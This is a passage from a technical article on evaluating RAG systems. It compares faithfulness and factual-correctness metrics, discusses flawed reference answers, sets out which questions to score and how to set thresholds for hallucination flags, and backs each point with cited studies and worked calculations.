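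But faithfulness is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Ru and colleagues asked annotators which answer in each of 280 pairs was more correct. The table shows how closely the difference in scores within each pair followed the annotators' preferences.

| Measure | Correlation with preferences on correctness |
|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.08 |
| Ragas answer correctness | 0.39 |
| RAGChecker | 0.50 |
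| A second annotator | 0.64 |

The systems in that study were all fairly faithful, averaging between 88% and 96%, so there was little variation for the score to detect. The Ericsson test had far more variation because nearly a third of the questions came with a wrong passage, which may be why low faithfulness was a better warning sign there.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) found a similar split on 96 questions in French about telecom business documents. Scores that compare the response only with the retrieved passages correlated weakly with two evaluators' ratings, while RAGChecker's scores, especially recall, correlated very strongly. The evaluators' five-point scale covered accuracy, relevance and the amount of detail, so incomplete answers lost marks, which probably favored recall. Brabant tested only one system and warns that a score could correlate well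 just by reflecting how hard each question is.

The two scores can also change by different amounts when a developer improves a system. *RAGentA* (2025) compares a system of several cooperating agents with an ordinary RAG system on 500 questions. Correctness, on a scale from −1 to 2, barely changed, from 0.826 to 0.835. Faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.636 to 0.704.

Even strong models can score well against the reference but poorly against the context. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) tested systems on 47 scientific questions, each with ten documents, some of them irrelevant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to the hidden reference answers in wording and meaning, but their faithfulness to the ten documents was only 0.56 and 0.55, while an ordinary RAG system built on the smaller model Gemma 4 scored 0.74. Michaels and Johnson conclude that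 the two stronger models answered mostly from memory. That is plausible, but the prompt asked for a synthesis of several passages, and the single judge model may have rejected claims that combined them.

### Finding the step at fault

A developer can't tell from a low score whether to fix the search step or the generator, the model that writes the answer. RAGChecker addresses this by running the same claim check among the response, the reference and the retrieved passages.

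Each claim in the response falls into one of four groups. The table shows the average share of claims in each group for GPT-4 with BM25, a keyword search method, on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas.

| Does the reference support the claim? | Do the passages support it? | RAGChecker's name for the share | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | 57.6% |
| Yes | No | Self-knowledge | 3.4% |
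| No | Yes | Noise sensitivity | 30.3% |
| No | No | Hallucination | 8.7% |

RAGChecker doesn't count the 3.4% of claims that were right but came from memory as "hallucination". The strict sense does, which makes the hallucination rate 12.1% and faithfulness 87.9%. The reference failed to support 39.0% of the claims, so treating all of those as hallucinations would have overestimated the strict rate by a factor of three. In each of the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested, the passages supported more than three quarters of the claims that the reference didn't. This is strong evidence against using low precision alone as a sign of hallucination.

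Ru and colleagues call the claims counted under noise sensitivity incorrect and attribute them to the generator picking up irrelevant or misleading material, but some are probably true details that the reference omits. RAGChecker also records whether each claim came from a relevant passage, meaning one that supports at least one reference claim. For GPT-4 with BM25, relevant passages accounted for 26.2 of the 30.3 percentage points of noise sensitivity. The researchers infer that models tend to rely on a relevant passage as a whole, including the parts that don't help to answer the question.

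To find out why something is missing from an answer, RAGChecker starts from the reference's claims and calculates two shares:

Claim recall = reference claims that the passages support / all reference claims

Context utilization = reference claims that both the passages and the response support / reference claims that the passages support

Suppose the reference has ten claims, the passages support seven of them, and the response includes four of those seven. Claim recall is 0.7 and context utilization is 4/7, or 0.57. The search step missed three claims and the generator left out another three, so both need work.

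For GPT-4 with BM25, claim recall was 74.0% and context utilization was 61.4%. Replacing BM25 with E5-Mistral, which searches by meaning, raised claim recall to 83.5% and lowered RAGChecker's hallucination share from 8.7% to 5.7%. But noise sensitivity rose from 30.3% to 32.4%, and context utilization hardly changed.

More detailed prompt instructions led to a similar trade-off in a separate test. They raised context utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%, but also raised noise sensitivity from 35.4% to 38.1%.

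These scores don't separate the two steps perfectly. Brabant found that claim recall correlated at nearly 0.7 with human ratings of the final answers, which seems too high for a measure of search quality alone. Claim recall may partly reflect how easy a question is, or how easily the model can extract the answer from the passages.

### When the reference is incomplete, outdated or wrong

Every score that uses a reference depends on the reference being good. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) examines tests for systems that answer from databases of linked facts, and finds several kinds of defect in the reference answers. When the question is which American actress is known for notable work in a film in which she also starred, the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan, although many others would qualify. When it is who the president of Peru is now, the reference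 answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. When it is where Andy Murray started playing tennis, the reference answer is "2005".

An incomplete reference lowers the precision of good answers. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) warns that references are likely to be incomplete for broad questions, such as how to open a small business, because the relevant material is scattered and annotators may not find all of it. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) describes a related problem when a checker compares whole answers. A reference often entails a partial answer, but it may not entail a full answer that adds valid detail, so the partial one can look better. Calculating recall as well shows that the partial answer is incomplete, but it doesn't help a valid alternative that the reference doesn't mention.

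An outdated reference can be worse, because it rewards outdated answers. A model that answers from old training data that Humala is president would score 1 for factual correctness, while a RAG system that used a current article would score 0 for factual correctness and 1 for faithfulness. The Taipei 101 answer got the same two scores, but there the passage was wrong. So when faithfulness is high and factual correctness is low, someone has to read both the reference and the passage to see which is wrong.

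Some references are wrong, even when a program calculates them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a set of 300 tax questions whose reference answers came from a program. The program didn't apply an instruction that one line of the calculation couldn't go below zero, and correcting this changed 27 of the answers (9%). In *LazyMem* (2026), three experts reviewed a test of memory for long conversations and found 19 questions whose references named the wrong person, gave the wrong date or made an unsupported claim about time.

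An efficient way to find such errors is to look at disagreements between references and responses. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a review of questions that have several correct answers. The researchers collected every answer from the original references and from any tested system, checked each one against Wikipedia and other sources, and marked it as a match, not a match or debatable. They removed the debatable answers from both the references and the responses before calculating the scores. A review based on only one system's answers would add the valid alternatives that this system found but could miss those that others found.

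References that contain more information than the user asked for need to be handled differently. Lee and colleagues include a grading prompt that gives the judge the question and warns that the reference may contain extra information. With the Ragas metric, someone has to trim the reference beforehand.

A model can help write references if its output is checked. Many of RAGChecker's references began as short answers that people had marked in source passages. RAGChecker used GPT-4 to expand these into full answers and kept only those in which the passages supported every claim. This guards against invented details, but a reference that passes the check can still leave something out.

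### Working without a written reference

The faithfulness score from Es and colleagues doesn't require a reference, but it can't detect when an answer is faithful to a wrong passage, so researchers have looked for other sources of evidence.

One option is to check claims against both the supplied passages and a larger collection of documents. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Listen to the Context* for 334 prompts about climate change. For each claim, the system ran a separate search for evidence in a collection of 756 documents, including reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The researchers also scored answers that models wrote without seeing any passages, to measure how often claims matched the passages by chance.

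| Model | Did the model see the passages? | Claims the passages support | Claims the collection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 33% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| ClimateGPT, 7 billion parameters | No | 25% | 59% |
| ClimateGPT, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 30% | 61% |
| ClimateGPT Faithful+ | No | 27% | 57% |
| ClimateGPT Faithful+ | Yes | 57% | 69% |

ClimateGPT, a model specialized in climate science, made little use of the passages. Giving it the passages raised its faithfulness only from 25% to 30%. It trails GPT-4o by just 13 points when its claims are checked against the larger collection, but by 42 points when they are checked against the passages. Thulke and colleagues traced the problem to training examples in which the supplied passages often didn't support the answers. Leaving those examples out produced Faithful+, which was much more faithful.

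The researchers treat the score against the collection as a lower bound on the share of true claims, because the search sometimes missed the evidence or the collection didn't contain it. The checker was also strict. On a separate set of climate claims, it correctly rejected 99.7% of those that annotators considered unsupported, but accepted only 20.6% of those they considered supported. It rejected, for example, the claim that global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction, because the evidence mentioned many species and the Arctic but not polar bears. This strictness probably makes the scores against the passages too low as well.

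A larger collection can show that a claim has support, but it doesn't show what an answer should have included. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose building a list of reference facts automatically. Their system searches for documents relevant to the question, extracts short facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The ratings give each fact a weight:

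Importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

The settings α and β control how much each rating counts, and the researchers set both to 1 for their combined score. Recall then becomes:

Weighted recall = total importance of the facts in the response / total importance of all the facts

Suppose a question asks what happened on Apollo 11. The landing date gets 5 for both ratings, Collins staying in orbit gets 3 for both, and the launch site gets 2 for both. Their weights are 2, 1 and 0.5. A response that includes the landing date and the launch site has a weighted recall of 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. One that includes Collins staying in orbit and the launch site has 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. Ordinary recall would be 0.67 for both, even though the second response leaves out the landing date.

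Jafari and colleagues found that models were better at including the few most important facts than at covering the whole list of facts. Their absolute scores should be treated with caution, however. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 13.3% on the FActScore biographies, whereas the much older ChatGPT scored 58% in Min and colleagues' original test. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the retrieved documents probably lacked evidence for many true claims. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing, noisy or conflicting documents can distort the list of facts and therefore recall.

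Relying on a model's own knowledge to judge correctness hasn't worked well either. Ma and colleagues trained a model to assess first whether the documents support a sentence and then, by reasoning from its own knowledge, whether the sentence is true. About 12% of the sentences in their test were incorrect, and the best version identified them with an F1 of only 0.34. Newer models may do better, but developers who need to catch outdated or incorrect documents should still write references for at least a sample of their questions.

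## Deciding which questions to score

A test set often mixes multiple-choice items, calculations and requests for a paragraph, and only some of the questions come with context. Some evaluators score factual correctness only for the questions with context. But the metric requires only a response and a reference, according to Alauda's guide *Evaluating RAG with Ragas*, so it can also score a closed-book answer if someone has written a reference for the question.

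### What published studies do

Published studies rarely explain such a restriction, and those that choose between metrics mostly base the choice on the form of the answer. The closest case is *PrismRAG* (2025), which trains a model to cope with distracting passages and tests it on 12 sets of context-based questions. For seven sets, an LLM judge compared the response with the reference. For the other five, the researchers used a claim-level checker similar to VeriScore because they consider it more suitable for long answers and questions with several possible answers.

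*Cite Pretrain* (2025) also picks a metric for each set of questions. For one set with short reference answers, it checks whether each one appears word for word in the response. For ELI5, whose questions need long explanations, it extracts three claims from each reference and uses NLI to check whether the response supports them. The models answer without a search step, so this is claim-level scoring of closed-book answers.

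Other researchers score both kinds of question. *Transforming dementia caregiver support with AI-powered social robotics* compares a RAG system with GPT-4o without retrieval on 52 caregivers' questions. It scores both for correctness but only the RAG system for faithfulness, since GPT-4o was given no passages to check its answers against. In *ManuRAG*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the Ragas metric to score GPT-4o, with and without retrieval, on all 1,515 questions in a manufacturing test, including 309 calculations and 471 multiple-choice questions.

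None of these papers gives a higher risk of hallucination as a reason to score only context-based questions, so the case for doing so has to rest on argument. Supporters could say that supplied text sets a definite standard, that long answers contain several claims, that a program can grade short answers by matching, that each score takes several model calls, and that hallucination is more likely when a model answers from context.

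### A definite standard

A supplied passage limits what counts as a good answer. If a user attaches a company's refund policy and asks what it says, two experts would probably write much the same reference answer. For a broad question with no passage, they might write very different ones, and a good response could score badly against either.

This is a good reason for caution with broad questions, but many closed-book questions aren't broad. The year of the Apollo 11 landing, for example, is equally definite with or without a passage. Factual correctness is also judged against the reference, not the context, so a passage helps only indirectly, by making the reference easier to write and check.

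Researchers have also used claim-level scoring on closed-book answers for years. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* gives FActScore as an example and links context-based tasks with faithfulness. So an evaluator who can compute only one claim-level score per question could reasonably reverse the usual restriction, scoring context-based answers for faithfulness and closed-book answers for factual correctness.

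### Long answers, short answers and matching

Splitting an answer into claims is useful when some of them may be right and others wrong. If the response and the reference each make only one claim, precision, recall and F1 are all 1 when the claims mean the same thing and all 0 when they conflict. In both cases, the metric uses several model calls to produce a score that only marks the answer as right or wrong.

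However, context-based questions don't always have long answers. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) collects nine benchmarks for systems that answer from documents or databases. It grades one by exact match on short factual answers and another by accuracy on answers of yes, no or maybe. In a third, the system only has to decide whether Wikipedia evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. If an evaluator scored every context-based question with factual correctness, it would run a claim splitter on all of these answers, even though most are too short to split.

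Matching works best when the form of the answer is fixed. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of experiments, chooses its scoring method by the form of the answer. It counts correct options for multiple-choice questions, accepts numbers within a range set by experts, and scores free-form answers with a rubric written by experts.

Short free-form answers are harder to match. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports that exact match was ineffective for short open questions because equivalent answers, such as "O(n)" and "linear time", can share no words. Checking whether one answer contained the other also worked poorly, so the researchers graded half of the responses by hand.

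*CapTrack* (2026) uses a method that takes less computation for multiple-choice questions. A program extracts the chosen option and compares it with the correct one. If the output doesn't follow the expected format, an LLM judge decides only whether it is equivalent to the reference. An evaluator could use the same kind of judge for short phrases.

There is some evidence that models can do this consistently. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three language models graded 850 free-form answers to questions about the news, and all three agreed on 94.7%. This suggests that the task was fairly clear-cut, though the models could have made the same mistakes.

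That study also compared open questions with multiple-choice versions, which are easier to grade. The chatbots were right 86.9% of the time when they could choose from options and about 70% to 71% when they had to answer in their own words. The ranking of the chatbots didn't change, so multiple-choice questions may be good enough for choosing between systems, but they overstate how often a system is right.

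Factual correctness can also give strange results on multiple-choice questions. In the manufacturing test, GPT-4o scored only 7.0% on them without a special prompt and 78.6% when prompted to reason step by step. Better knowledge of manufacturing is unlikely to explain the difference, especially since the same prompt raised its score on the review questions only from 38.0% to 40.5%. The first set of answers was probably in a form that didn't match the references. A program that counts how many responses contain a recognizable option would have revealed such a problem before anyone ran claim-level scoring.

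### Does context make errors more likely?

The argument about hallucination risk combines three separate matters: how often answers are wrong with and without context, how often a model adds unsupported claims when it has context, and how much harm an error does when readers trust the source.

The argument is also trivially true under the strict definition of hallucination. Only a context-based answer can contain a hallucination, because a closed-book answer has no context to check it against. A fair comparison between the two kinds of question has to count factual errors instead.

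Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, made this comparison with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered the same six sets of questions with and without context. The context supported the right answer in three sets and a wrong one in the other three. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models.

| Question set | Answer that the context supports | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
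|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Right | 36.4% | 70.9% |
| TriviaQA | Right | 66.0% | 86.4% |
| SQuAD | Right | 28.6% | 87.4% |
| ConflictBank | Wrong | 50.9% | 16.4% |
| NQ-Swap | Wrong | 71.7% | 34.2% |
| CounterFact | Wrong | 81.5% | 26.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B showed both effects. Good context raised its accuracy on SQuAD from 31.2% to 94.2%. Misleading context lowered its accuracy on NQ-Swap from 91.5% to 42.0%, even though the models' prompt included a warning that the context might be misleading and an instruction to put the true answer first.

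Across the three sets with misleading context, 57.9% of answers repeated the false information. A faithfulness score would miss these errors, but a factual correctness score would catch them if the reference is right. This is a better argument for scoring context-based questions than the claim that they are riskier overall.

On average, good context raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and misleading context lowered it by 42. If the same effects held in a mixed set, context would do more harm than good only if nearly half of the questions or more came with misleading passages. This estimate is rough because the two groups contain different questions and the calculation assumes that every passage supports either the right answer or a wrong one.

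Many real passages do neither. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, tested models on 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, using Reddit posts as the documents. Only 16% of the documents supported the right verdict, 11% were misleading and the rest were unrelated. Without documents, the models judged 57% to 75% of the claims correctly, and every model did worse when given potentially misleading posts. The test is hard for language models by design, since a document counted as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. Still, it shows that misleading documents can lower accuracy even when they are uncommon, if helpful ones are also scarce.

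Retrieval did better in medicine. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested 25 models on 104 questions, and retrieval raised their average accuracy from 67% to 75%. A radiologist judged the retrieved context fully relevant for 48 of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 68% to 81%. These figures imply that accuracy on the other 56 rose from roughly 66% to 70%. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped a little even when some of the material was wrong or off-topic.

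Context can also reduce invented sources. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* examined the citations in answers to 100 questions about eye health. The share of citations to works that didn't exist was 45.3% without retrieval and 18.8% with it.

Stronger models don't remove the benefit either. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that supplying relevant text improved the answers of models of every size tested, on biographies, mathematics and general questions. The gain in mathematics shrank as the models grew. The tests assumed a search step that always finds enough material to answer the question, so they don't show how often a real system supplies good context.

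### Sufficient context

Much of the conflicting evidence makes sense if the evaluator separates questions by whether the context contains enough information to answer them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea and a method for sorting questions by it. When the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered very well. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often hallucinated or declined even with sufficient context.

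Joren and colleagues also used the sufficiency label to help decide when a model should decline to answer. Among the questions that the models still answered, this improved the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may decline more readily, but the label is still useful for evaluation. A person or a judge model labels each context as sufficient or insufficient without seeing the response, and the evaluator reports the scores for the two groups separately. A low score with sufficient context suggests a fault in the generator, while a low score with insufficient context could mean that the search step failed and the model guessed.

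A passage can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. The altered passages in NQ-Swap, for example, contain a clear but false answer to each question. Finding such cases requires checking the passages against the references.

### How often models add unsupported claims

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) notes that models still hallucinate when the passages are correct and sufficient, and suggests that this is more likely when a model relies far more on its memory than on the passages. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) reports that unsupported claims are less likely when the context contains the evidence. If the search finds little, however, the model can answer from memory and assign a high probability to claims the context doesn't support. A developer therefore can't use the model's confidence to decide which of these answers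 to check.

The most recent error counts are low. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three RAG systems and a baseline without retrieval. Excluding questions planted to test gaps in the systems' knowledge, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers in 3,000 and Gemini with retrieval gave 70, a little over 2% each. These are rates of wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with rates of unsupported claims.

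Most of the wrong answers came when the search had returned sources that didn't settle the question. CustomGPT.ai usually declined to answer when its search found nothing, and these cases made up 258 of the 289 ordinary questions it declined. A system that rarely answers without sources will have sources attached to nearly all of its answers, including the wrong ones, so this pattern doesn't show that sources make errors more likely.

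On the *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*, run by the company kluster.ai, 13 of the 17 models have a higher hallucination rate with context than without. At first, this seems to be strong evidence that context raises the risk of hallucination.

| Model | Hallucination rate with context | Hallucination rate without context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.57% | 0.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.21% | 0.60% |
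| GPT-4o | 6.05% | 0.64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.10% | 12.50% |
| Magistral Small | 8.62% | 28.07% |

But the two columns use different questions and different standards. With context, an answer counts as hallucinated if it introduces facts that aren't in the document, even if they are true. Without context, the checker uses web searches to look for factual mistakes in the answer. A strong model could therefore score worse with context simply because it added correct background.

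The rates also depend on the setup. For Llama 3.3 70B, moving the document from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, raised the rate from 2.12% to 4.63%. The company sells the detector that produced the verdicts, and the models listed are from 2025 or earlier. Better evidence would come from giving current models the same questions with and without context and checking all the answers for factual errors in the same way.

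### How much harm an error does

An error in a context-based answer may do more harm because it appears to come from a trusted document. For example, a customer has less reason to doubt a wrong refund deadline if the chatbot is summarizing the company's policy than if it has no access to the policy. The studies above didn't test this, because they counted errors and didn't measure their effects on readers.

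The harm a wrong answer can cause also depends on its subject. *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification* describes high factual correctness as vital in healthcare, particularly for medication instructions. A wrong dose is dangerous whether the model misread a label or relied on its training data.

An evaluator can estimate the risk from each type of question by multiplying its error rate by the average harm an error does. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 20% of closed-book questions and 8% of context-based ones. The context-based questions carry more risk only if their errors do more than 2.5 times as much harm on average. A law firm whose staff rely on contract summaries might reasonably think they do, while the developer of a quiz app probably wouldn't.

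Short answers can be risky as well. *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) describes short factual questions as riskier than other kinds because they allow only a few possible answers. This is weak evidence, since the paper gives it as a reason for studying such questions and doesn't set out to test it. But it suggests that an evaluator who scores only long answers still needs some way to grade short ones.

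The evidence therefore supports checking context-based answers closely, especially when the search step is unreliable, but it doesn't justify leaving out closed-book answers on the assumption that they are safer.

### Sorting a set of 1,000 questions

The strongest reasons for scoring or excluding a question concern the form of the answer and the quality of the reference. An evaluator can turn these reasons into a sorting procedure and should complete it before any system answers the questions.

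1. Find the questions without a trustworthy reference. Write references for them, or use only faithfulness if they come with context.
2. Sort the rest by the answer they call for: an option, a number, a short phrase or a longer text.
3. Match options and numbers with a program. For short phrases, try matching first and send the failures to an LLM judge.
4. Use factual correctness for the longer texts, with or without context.
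5. Add faithfulness for the longer texts that come with context.

Suppose a set contains 1,000 questions, all with good references. If one call can check all the claims in an answer, the Ragas metric takes four model calls per question (two for splitting and two for checking), or 4,000 for the whole set. The table shows the calls needed after sorting, excluding any for faithfulness.

| Type of question | Questions | Grading method | Model calls |
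|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 250 | Match the option | 0 |
| Number | 150 | Accept a set range | 0 |
| Short phrase | 200 | Match, then use an LLM judge if needed | At most 200 |
| Longer text with context | 250 | Factual correctness | 1,000 |
| Longer text, closed-book | 150 | Factual correctness | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | | At most 1,800 |

Sorting saves at least 2,200 calls, or 55%. Scoring faithfulness for the 250 longer context-based answers would add 500 calls if the metric splits and checks each response separately, or 250 if it reuses the claims from factual correctness.

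Sorting by context alone would work less well. If half of the 600 multiple-choice, number and short-phrase questions came with context, the evaluator would apply factual correctness to 550 questions, using 2,200 calls. That is more calls than sorting by the form of the answer takes, and the 150 longer closed-book answers would still have no score.

The proportion saved depends on the checker. Chen and colleagues note that some systems have to run the checking model again for every claim. If the longer responses and references contain five claims each, each of those questions takes two calls for splitting and ten for checking. A short answer with one claim still takes four calls in total. Scoring everything would then take 7,200 calls, and scoring the sorted set would take at most 5,000. The saving is still at least 2,200 calls, but that is now only 31% of the total, because the questions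 that sorting removes take the fewest calls to score.

### What selective scoring misses

The largest gap is in closed-book answers. Suppose a team switches to a new model and scores only the longer context-based answers. Average precision on those answers stays at 0.90, but on the 150 longer closed-book answers it falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The average across all 400 longer answers therefore falls from 0.86 to 0.79, and the team doesn't see the drop in its scores.

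If the budget doesn't cover all 150 questions, the team could score a random 50, which would take 200 calls. That would probably be enough to notice a large change, but not a small one.

The team can also miss errors if it sorts questions after the system runs. If it classes a question as context-based only when the search returns something, questions with failed searches move to the closed-book group and drop out of the score. More search failures could then even raise the average by removing the hardest questions. Each question should therefore keep the label it had before the system ran.

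Matching also misses errors. Li and colleagues ask the model for an explanation along with its choice of option. If a program checks only the option, a response with the correct option can get full marks even if its explanation contains false claims. If users will read the explanations, the evaluator should score at least a sample of them as longer texts.

### Why averages over different questions can't be compared

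Scores vary with the type of question, so an average depends on which questions the evaluator included. In *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026), one system's factual correctness is 0.35 on factual questions, 0.41 on questions that need judgment and 0.49 on a third type. A different mix of questions could raise or lower the overall score of 0.42 even if the system stayed the same. The paper attributes the low overall score to exact string matching, but the Ragas metric doesn't work that way. Comparing the score with another team's would therefore be risky even on the same questions.

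The manufacturing results show how misleading such a comparison can be. The next table gives the published scores for each question type, with an overall average weighted by the number of questions.

| System | Calculations | Multiple-choice | Review questions | All 1,515 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 7.0% | 38.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 56.2% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 55.5% |
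| Ordinary RAG system | 59.5% | 85.2% | 45.5% | 60.7% |

The RAG system scores higher than both versions of GPT-4o on every type of question. But if one team reported 55.5% for step-by-step GPT-4o on all the questions, and another reported 45.5% for the RAG system on only the review questions, retrieval would seem to have made the answers worse.

Mixing grading methods within one average causes a similar problem. In *PrismRAG*, the new training method raises the average score across 12 sets of questions from 78.4% to 83.8%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the five sets graded by the claim-level checker, where the average rises from 79.8% to 92.4%. On the seven sets graded by an LLM judge, it rises only from 77.3% to 77.7%. The training may suit the five sets better, or the checker may be biased toward the way the trained model writes. Grading a sample of the same answers with both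 methods would help show which explanation is right.

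## Turning scores into hallucination flags

A developer needs a rule that turns a faithfulness score, such as 0.9, into a decision to show the answer to a user, block it or send it to a person for review. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same answer.

### Three rules for flagging an answer

One rule flags an answer if its F1 is below a threshold, another if its precision is below a threshold, and a third if it contains any unsupported claim. The table applies these rules to three answers about a medicine. The reference contains 20 claims and the context supports the same 20, so checking against either text gives the same verdicts.

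| Answer | Precision | F1 | F1 below 0.7 | Precision below 0.9 | Any unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 20 claims and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.67 | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| All 20 claims and 20 invented ones | 0.50 | 0.67 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| All 20 claims, but with an invented dose | 0.95 | 0.95 | No flag | No flag | Flag |

The first two answers have the same F1, although only the second contains invented claims, so no F1 threshold can separate them. Precision can, but it is an average, so in the third answer the 19 correct claims outweigh the wrong dose, which may matter most to a patient. Because real references are often incomplete, the developer should also calculate precision against the context.

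*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the third rule. In its example, a user asks about the rules for a free trial, and the answer makes five claims. The context supports two of them, contradicts two (that the policy applies to all users and that verification isn't required), and doesn't mention one (that the trial includes priority email support). Faithfulness is therefore 0.4, and the system flags the answer.

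This rule could have gone wrong on the claim that verified new users can get a seven-day extension, because the evidence for it is spread over three sentences. The system first checks the claim against short overlapping pieces of the context, and no single piece supports it. The system then checks the full context and finds the support. Without that second check, the system would have flagged an otherwise sound answer because of this one claim.

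In a set of 408 answers, the system flagged 71.8% of the hallucinated ones, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

The Factuality Entailment Decomposition score, from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, is a compromise between averaging and flagging any unsupported claim. It combines the scores of the n claims with a geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down further than it would an ordinary average:

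Hallucination score = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If any claim scores 0 or less, meaning that the evidence against it is at least as strong as the evidence for it, the hallucination score is 1. If 19 claims score 0.95 and the last scores 0.02, the hallucination score is 0.22, compared with 0.10 using an ordinary average. If the last claim scores −0.02 instead, the hallucination score is 1. A claim that the text doesn't mention is likely to score close to 0, so a tiny error in the classifier's estimates could change whether the system flags the answer.

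### How small error rates add up

Flagging an answer whenever any of its claims is judged unsupported requires a very accurate checker. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. An answer with 20 claims, all supported, has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of passing, so the rule wrongly flags 33% of such answers. If the answers have five claims, it wrongly flags 10%. Lowering the rate to 5% for 20-claim answers would require a checker that wrongly rejects only about one supported claim in 390.

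In practice, the checker's mistakes probably aren't independent. If one ambiguous passage leads it to reject several claims in the same answer, the false alarms fall in fewer answers, and the rule flags less than 33% of sound answers.

Requiring two unsupported claims to flag an answer would lower the figure from 33% to 6% in the independent case, but the rule would miss most answers with only one invented claim. It is probably better to have a stronger model or a person recheck only the rejected claims. A sound answer with 20 claims has 0.4 wrongly rejected claims on average, so this takes little work.

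A flag's usefulness also depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound answers. It would flag 40 hallucinated answers and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

- It catches 40 of the 50 hallucinated answers and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound answers.
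- Only 40 of its 135 flags, or 30%, are right.

If half of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, 400 of the same detector's 450 flags would be correct, or 89%. The share of correct flags in a published test therefore may not carry over to a system with a different hallucination rate. Accuracy is misleading too, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of the answers in the first example.

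### Setting a threshold on labelled examples

A developer can choose a threshold by having people label some of the system's own answers as hallucinated or sound. The developer first decides which kind of mistake to limit.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) chooses a threshold that limits the share of hallucinations missed. Each answer gets a risk score, which is higher when the answer looks less supported. Suppose a developer has 99 hallucinated examples and wants to miss at most 5% of hallucinations. The developer sorts the examples' scores from lowest to highest, takes the fifth-lowest as the threshold, and flags every answer that scores at least that high. If a new hallucinated answer comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to their 99 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 5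 in 100.

This limits missed hallucinations but not false alarms, as Sinha's tests show. The risk score combined three measures of how closely an answer matched the documents, including one from an NLI model.

| Hallucinated answers | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-3 biographies | 97% | 50% |
| Answers from several models (RAGTruth) | 95% | 88% |
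| ChatGPT answers (HaluEval) | 95% | 100% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they have little to do with the document. The ChatGPT answers differed from the sound ones only in details, and the two groups had average risk scores of 0.33 and 0.30. Catching 95% of the hallucinations required a threshold so low that the detector flagged everything. A developer who set the threshold on artificial errors could therefore badly misjudge how well the detector would work.

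GPT-4o mini, prompted as a judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of the sound ChatGPT answers. It caught fewer hallucinations (67%), but Sinha estimates that similarity scores would wrongly flag about 78% of sound answers at that detection rate. The NLI part of the risk score did no better than the other parts, and a stronger combination of two NLI models wrongly flagged 57%. These methods scored whole answers or sentences, so NLI may do better on separate claims.

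To limit false alarms instead, the developer sorts the scores of sound examples and puts the threshold near the top. A 1% limit needs at least 99 sound examples, because with fewer, no score is high enough to guarantee it. In either case, the developer should measure both false alarms and missed hallucinations on a second set of labelled answers, and repeat the process after changing the splitter, the checker or the model that writes the answers.

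### Detectors that reason before deciding

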